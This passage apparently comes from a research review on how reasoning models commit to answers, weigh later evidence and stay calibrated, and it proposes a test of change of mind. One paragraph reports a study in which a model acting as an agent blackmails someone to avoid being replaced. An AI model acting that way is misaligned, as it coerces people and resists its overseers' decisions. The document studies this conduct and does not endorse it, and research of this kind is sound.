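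Other studies found that reasoning models expressed confidence more accurately. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), accuracy of confidence improved as the chain of thought went on. Removing parts of the text showed that exploring alternatives and backtracking contributed to this improvement, which is hard to explain if those passages only justify a fixed answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that stated confidence tracked the chance of being right more closely in reasoning models than in others. On tasks with several valid solutions, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that models with long chains of thought became less confident as the tasks got harder, while models with short ones stayed confident and missed more solutions.

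The effect can differ by topic even for one model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared confidence before and after solving a problem. Solving the problem made Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration much worse on logic questions but only slightly worse on trivia.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that longer reasoning can lock a model into its first hypothesis, but their data give little support for this. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions. Accuracy rose from 46% with no reasoning to 74% with heavy reasoning, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy fell from 49 points to about 25. Only 42% of the responses in the study were usable. The reported calibration errors also cannot be right. With heavy reasoning, they report an error of 1.5 points, but calibration error can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy,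 which was about 25 points.

### Biases that more reasoning leaves in place

A longer chain of thought might also help a model discount irrelevant information. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested this with 30 short decision scenarios covering six known human biases. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in an irrelevant feature, such as a number mentioned before an estimate. Seven models answered each version repeatedly, and the reasoning models did so under several different limits on their thinking.

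Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning, and no model became reliably less biased as it used more reasoning tokens. In all seven models, estimates shifted towards an irrelevant number, an effect called anchoring. When Kraishan described the same options as losses rather than gains, the models' choices shifted in the opposite direction to people's.

One of the six biases is people's tendency to persist with a course of action because they have already invested in it. All seven models leaned slightly the other way, although the effect was not reliable across the five scenarios. This does not conflict with Gemma's tendency to stick with its own displayed answers, since the commitment here was part of the scenario rather than one the model had made.

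The study provides less evidence about long reasoning than its design suggests. The limits ranged up to 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting with thinking switched on, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit, and their average length varied little between settings. Five scenarios per bias are also too few to detect small effects. Asking models to restate the numbers in the prompt reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by about a tenth, and the reduction was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

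### Countable evidence and contested judgement

Reasoning helps most clearly when the evidence is in the prompt and a rule fixes how much each item should count. In the letter task, every target letter has a weight of one, and a model can check a written count against the sequence. The button game is similar once the player has seen the colours. In these tasks, reasoning lets the model work through a calculation that it does poorly in one step.

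An opinion from a Reddit forum comes with no such rule, and the model has to supply the considerations itself, so an initial leaning can influence the result more. The button game suggests a related weakness, because reasoning improved how models used evidence much more than how they chose which evidence to collect.

The studies also used different models and measured different things, so the nature of the task is probably not the whole explanation. Xue and colleagues measured the influence of evidence on answers, He and colleagues measured a reader's beliefs, and the calibration studies mostly used the model's own statements. *Martingale Score* provides the best comparison because it used the same models and judge across tasks, and it found nearly three times as much entrenchment on Reddit opinions as on forecasts. But forecasts also require judgement, and none of the tasks in that study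 had evidence that a model could simply count.

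## Adapting change-of-mind experiments to reasoning traces

In the moving-dot experiments, researchers chose how strong the later evidence was and which answer it favoured, so they could work out how much weight people gave it. Nobody appears to have controlled the evidence a reasoning model receives partway through its chain of thought in this way. Forced answering adds no evidence. Zhou and colleagues inserted false corrections into a model's mathematics, but gave it no reason to believe them. In the advice experiments, the prompt stated how often the adviser was right, but the advice came in a new turn and most of the models answered without reasoning. A test that combined these methods could tell the four accounts apart. No one has reported running such a test, so the design here is a proposal.

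### The proposed test

1. Let a reasoning model work on a question with two possible answers. After every sentence, copy the text so far and force an answer in the copy.
2. Mark commitment at the first point where the same answer has had a forced-answer probability above 0.9 at five successive checks.
3. At that point, insert a report from a source of stated reliability, such as a checking program that is right on 80% of similar questions. Vary the reliability from 50% to 99%. Let the report support the model's answer in some versions and oppose it in others, and use a neutral passage of the same length as a baseline.
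4. Sample 100 continuations of each version. Force an answer straight after the insertion and at intervals after that, then record the final answer.

The rule in step 2 uses only text the model has already written, so it avoids the hindsight needed to identify markers such as the last switch. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) already uses a similar rule, ending the reasoning once a model has given the same answer for a fixed number of consecutive chunks.

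The arithmetic is simpler with two options, where a source that is right 80% of the time provides evidence of 4 to 1 for the option it names. With four options and errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the same source favours that option over each of the others by 12 to 1. The calculation also assumes that the source's mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

The design has a large advantage over the human experiments it adapts, because experimenters can restart a model from exactly the same text as often as they like. They can't return a person to the moment just after a choice, so each human trial gives one outcome under one condition. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) ran 100 continuations from each sentence of a trace to see how the outcomes changed. In the proposed test, every version of the report would follow the same text, so differences between questions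 could not explain differences between versions.

### Working the numbers

Suppose that answers reached in this way are right 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. An opposing report from the 80% source divides those odds by 4, to 2.25 to 1, so a balanced weigher's belief falls to 0.69. With a gain bias that halves the weight of opposing evidence, the report divides the odds by only 2, the square root of 4, and belief falls to 0.82. A head start of one log-odds unit multiplies the original odds by e, or about 2.7, before the report divides them by 4, and belief ends at 0.86.

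In general, if the source has reliability r,

log-odds after the report = ln 9 + b − g ln[r/(1 − r)]

where b is the head start and g the weight of opposing evidence. For a supporting report the last term is positive, and g is replaced by the weight of supporting evidence, which is 1 in every column of the table.

| Report | Balanced (b = 0, g = 1) | Starting-point bias (b = 1, g = 1) | Gain bias (b = 0, g = 0.5) |
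|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes, 50% reliable | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Opposes, 80% reliable | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Opposes, 95% reliable | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Opposes, 99% reliable | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Supports, 80% reliable | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The two biases differ by only four points at 80% reliability and give the same result at about 88%. At 95% their order is reversed, so the experimenter needs to test several levels of reliability.

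Supporting reports distinguish a gain bias from an equally large loss of sensitivity to all later evidence, which would give 0.95 in the bottom row instead of 0.97. That difference is hard to detect so close to certainty, so a lower commitment threshold, such as 0.7, would make the comparison easier.

A head start is easy to overlook because the forced answer already includes it. A model with this bias would show a probability of 0.96 when it commits, and an opposing report would then lower its odds by the full factor of 4. It would look like a model that weighs evidence evenly but had better reasons for its answer. To detect the excess confidence, the experimenter has to compare the 0.96 with how often such answers are right.

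Final answers are a coarser measure than probabilities. A model that is still 69% sure of its first answer and always gives its most likely answer will never switch, so every column predicts no changes of mind at 80% reliability. The answer should switch once the source's reliability passes 90% for a model that weighs evidence evenly, 96% with the head start and 99% with the gain bias.

The other two accounts do not give a curve of this kind.

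| Account | As opposing reports get more reliable | After a supporting report | Across continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced integration | Belief falls by the full strength of the report | Belief rises by the same amount in log-odds | Most continuations shift by similar amounts |
| Biased integration, head start | Belief falls by the full strength, from too high a level | Belief rises by the full strength | Most continuations shift by similar amounts |
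| Biased integration, gain | Belief falls by less than the full strength | Belief rises by more than it falls | Most continuations shift by similar amounts |
| Checking | Little effect unless the report prompts a check that finds an error | Little change | Some continuations keep the answer firmly and others drop it |
| Rationalisation | No change | No change | The text ignores the report or explains it away |

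To identify checking, the experimenter needs some questions that the model can work out again and some that depend on a remembered fact, because rechecking is less likely to correct errors on the second kind. Rationalisation is harder to establish, because a model that keeps its answer despite a contradicting report that is 99% reliable might still change it after a more reliable report.

### What the model can see of its own answer

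Comparing four further versions of the experiment would show whether any bias comes from the model's earlier text. The first leaves the reasoning in place. The second deletes it and gives the model only the question and the report, as in the advice experiments that hid the first answer. The third moves the reasoning to the prompt and attributes it to another model. The fourth also puts the reasoning in the prompt but correctly attributes it to the model itself, because moving text from the chain of thought to the prompt may itself change its influence. The model's belief before the report will differ between versions, so each needs its own baseline.

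Another control comes from experiments in which people saw two streams of evidence and, between them, either made a choice or gave an unrelated response. Experimenters normally force an answer in a copy of the reasoning trace and then discard the copy. They could instead leave the answer in the text in half of the runs and replace it with an unrelated statement in the other half. Because the reasoning up to that point is identical, any difference in how later evidence affects the model's answer would come from stating the earlier one.

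### Reading belief from a forced answer

The predictions are about belief, which a forced answer may measure poorly. Kumaran reports that the probabilities of answer tokens are heavily saturated in reasoning models, or bunched near 0 or 1. If nearly every forced answer has a probability of 0.99, a threshold of 0.9 excludes few of them, and a fall from 0.90 to 0.69 may be undetectable.

One alternative is to use logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible tokens before converting them to probabilities. With two options, the difference between their logits is the log-odds in the equation above, and it can keep changing when the probability is almost 1. But it does not always behave like a running total of evidence, as Kumaran and colleagues found on complex visual reasoning. Experimenters should therefore first check that larger logit differences go with more accurate answers, and rescale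 the differences if necessary.

Experiments should also check how a model interprets "80% reliable", because it may not treat it as evidence of 4 to 1. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine open-weight models evidence about a coin, recorded their estimates and then showed them more tosses. The estimate alone doesn't reveal how much evidence it is based on. Someone who starts with no opinion will put the chance of heads at 0.50 after seeing either one head in two tosses or 20 heads in 40. One more head raises the estimate to 0.60 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second.

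Li and colleagues measured how far the new tosses moved each model and used this to calculate how much weight it gave the earlier evidence, expressed as a number of tosses. A perfect reasoner would give 64 tosses a weight of 64, whether they appeared as a sequence or as a count of heads and tails. The models gave them a weight of 20 to 53 as a sequence and 9 to 151 as a count. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion. When the counts were first written out in a reasoning step, the weight was 58 to 67 in either form.

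An apparent gain bias might therefore come from the wording of a report. To rule this out, the experimenter can show the same sentence to a model that has not yet chosen an answer and measure how far it shifts the log-odds. Dividing the shift after commitment by this baseline shift gives an estimate of g. Using identical wording for supporting and opposing reports also helps.

The study also gives a reason not to create commitment artificially. Li and colleagues used steering to give models the estimate that a longer or more one-sided record of tosses would have produced. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, sixteen new tosses eliminated the effect, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. An answer produced by steering may therefore be easier to change than one the model reached by reasoning.

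### Inserted text and altered reasoning

A model might discount a report because it would not have written those words at that point. Macar and colleagues tested this in a fictional scenario where a model, acting as an agent, can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical objections or suggested alternatives. Sentences that were handwritten, or taken from other models or the same model's other traces, had little effect on the rate of blackmail. The effects were much larger when they had the model rewrite a sentence from the same point and kept versions with the intended meaning. Some of these replacements eliminated blackmail.

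Besides the foreign wording, another reason may be that sentences a model writes in context can refer to the details of the case, which could make them better arguments. A model's own objections are also harder to use in the proposed test because nobody knows how strong they should be. A practical compromise is to present the report as the output of a software tool, where a model should expect text from outside.

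Models rarely report that someone has edited their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the traces of four open reasoning models and asked the models whether each trace had been changed. Even with this warning, accuracy was usually only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and without it, the models did no better than chance. They detected changes to other models' reasoning about as well as changes to their own. In a separate test, they were told that one step had been inserted and had to find it. On one benchmark, they located an irrelevant step 42.5–89.5% of the time, but they almost never located a paraphrased step or the place where a step had been deleted.

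A model can nevertheless process edited text differently without reporting the edit. Kang, Musker and colleagues studied this in *Schrödinger's CoT* (2026), a Brown University paper, using gpt-oss-20b and sums of two three-digit numbers. The model works in steps, such as 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541. They changed a digit so that the second step began with 611, then recorded whether the model continued with 641, which follows from the altered number, or with the original 541.

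In the ordinary test, the model followed the altered number at this step only 21.1% of the time. When its attention was fixed to the patterns from unedited sums, it followed the altered number 73.3% of the time. With attention patterns from other edited sums, the figure was 14.7%, so fixing attention does not by itself make the model follow the altered number. Editing the step seems to have changed how the model used it, and the ordinary test therefore understated the step's influence in unedited reasoning.

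The low figure may be less troubling than it seems, because the text still contained the original question and, just before the altered 611, the correct 511. Relying on them was a sensible response to a contradiction. In a test where the model could continue freely after an edit, people labelled 60 of its continuations. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). In another 23.3%, it reached the right answer by adding a step that explained the error away or by ignoring its own working.

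The proposed test avoids part of this problem because it adds a report and leaves the existing reasoning intact. A report from a fallible program can contradict the model's answer without making any earlier line false. The insertion could still change how the model uses its earlier text, and the neutral passage would control only for the interruption. Reports that are 50% reliable are a better control for the disagreement, since they contradict the answer but carry no information.

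### Tokens are not time

In the diffusion model, evidence accumulates over seconds, and Rollwage and colleagues needed response times to separate a shifted starting point from a shifted drift. The number of tokens in a chain of thought seems like a natural substitute for response time. De Varda and colleagues reported in 2025 that, across seven reasoning tasks, problems that take people longer also tend to produce longer traces.

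In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed those data and found that the resemblance is limited. On 400 visual puzzles, trace length in five reasoning models had reliable but weak rank correlations with human response time, from 0.16 to 0.30. Among attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' successful traces were about 21% shorter than their failed ones.

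People sometimes gave up quickly, which explains part of the difference. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the puzzle grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Failed model traces contained more hedging words such as "wait" than successful ones of the same length. The pattern was similar on questions that required intuition about physical and social situations. On a relational reasoning task, however, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle and may not describe repeated attempts by one model.

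These results make it risky to treat token counts as seconds in a diffusion model. The basic model predicts that right and wrong choices take equally long on average when there is no starting-point bias and the strength of evidence is fixed. It would need different additions to explain the human results and the language-model results. Tokens also don't all add the same amount of evidence, since one line may complete a calculation and the next three may repeat it.

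The experimenter can avoid the problem by counting reports instead of tokens. If several reports of known reliability arrive one after another, each should move the running total by a known amount, as each shape did in the experiments with monkeys. To find out what the text between reports contributes, the experimenter could randomly assign different token limits to runs that start from the same point. Wang proposes a similar experiment to measure how much more likely extra reasoning makes a right answer.

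### Effects that come from selecting cases

The way a researcher sorts the results of a change-of-mind experiment can also make a bias appear where there is none. Psychologists learned this from the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate all the items again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. For half a century, most psychologists took this "spreading" as evidence that people rationalise their choices.

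Chen and Risen (2010) pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the ratings of chosen and rejected items should spread apart even if choosing has no effect on preferences. Ratings are imprecise, so two items with equal ratings are seldom equally liked. The person tends to choose the one they preferred all along and to rate it higher the second time.

To demonstrate this, they had 80 people rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made the choice between the two rankings, and the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places on average. The other half chose after both rankings, so the choice could not have affected either ranking, yet the prints still moved apart by 1.75 places. In a second study, where the choice mattered more to the participants, the figures were 1.94 and 0.94, a difference that was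 not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the mathematical proof behind this criticism contains an error, though they recovered a version of the result. The practical problem remains, because when Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people whose preferences never changed, the usual analysis still found spreading. Choosing does seem to have some effect on preferences, however. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that had removed the artefact and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

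The same mistake is easy to make with reasoning traces. Suppose a model's first forced answer gives A and B 50% each on every question, even though the model has a stable leaning of 80% towards A on half of the questions and 80% towards B on the rest. It picks its final answer with those probabilities, and a later forced answer matches the leaning. When the questions are sorted by final answer, the model's average confidence in the option it chose appears to rise from 50% to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The leaning never changed, but the rise could be mistaken for an effect of choosing.

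The commitment threshold can create an effect in the opposite direction. Forced-answer probabilities fluctuate from sentence to sentence, and some points will pass 0.9 partly by chance. The next reading will tend to be lower whatever the experimenter inserts, so an opposing report will seem stronger than it is and a supporting one weaker. The same fall should follow the neutral passage, so the experimenter can subtract it. The experimenter also has to assign reports without seeing how a trace ends, and keep every continuation in the analysis, including those that ignore the report or run out of tokens. Dropping unfinished continuations would bring back the survivorship problem that makes accuracy seem to fall with length.

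### Fitting a diffusion model

No one appears to have fitted a drift-diffusion model with post-decision accumulation to reasoning traces, judging by searches of preprints posted since 2025. Two studies have used related models. *Mean-Field Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats reasoning as the discovery of clues and fits an equation to the average rate at which models find them. Its curves average many traces and do not describe how evidence for and against an answer accumulates within one. The model that Guiomar and colleagues fitted to the button game is closer, because it describes individual choices. It uses the same parameters for people and language models, including memory and a bias towards particular choices. But the players gathered evidence only before giving a final answer, so the model has no stage after commitment.

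For such a fit, the reports in the proposed test would set the drift, and the spread between continuations after a neutral passage would give an estimate of the noise. The rest could follow the analysis by Rollwage and colleagues, which tested for shifts in the starting point and the drift. It also let confidence change the distance between the bounds, so that a person who simply became more or less cautious after a confident choice would not seem biased. A version for language models would need the same allowance, since a model might need more evidence for either answer after a report.

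A diffusion model could fit the average across traces well even if each trace contained a sudden jump, so the experimenter would also have to compare it with a jump model on single traces.

### Which models such a test can reach

Nearly all the work that interrupts, edits or probes long reasoning uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Kang, Musker and colleagues ran their attention tests on a 20-billion-parameter model doing simple addition. Wang tested six reasoning models and Napa and colleagues tested four. All were open-weight, though some were large, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5. Napa and colleagues say they left out the leading closed models because, as of May 2026, their interfaces did not let users supply the beginning of a chain of thought.

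Researchers have tested closed models mainly with methods that need only a prompt and a reply, such as reversed questions, advice in a new turn and rebus puzzles. There is therefore little public evidence about when the strongest current models settle on an answer, or how much the reasoning after that point could change it. Results from smaller models may not apply to them. Early answers were more common in larger models, and evidence weighting in Li and colleagues' coin task did not improve with size. However, reasoning models gave far fewer contradictory pairs of answers than older models did.

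A reduced version of the proposed test could run on closed models. The experimenter would give the model a tool for registering a provisional answer, and the tool would reply with a report of stated reliability. Registering an answer would mark commitment, like a key press in the human experiments, so the experimenter would not need to interrupt or edit the reasoning. However, the model might register an answer before settling on one, or defend an answer because it had registered it. Running both versions on the same open model would show how large these effects are.
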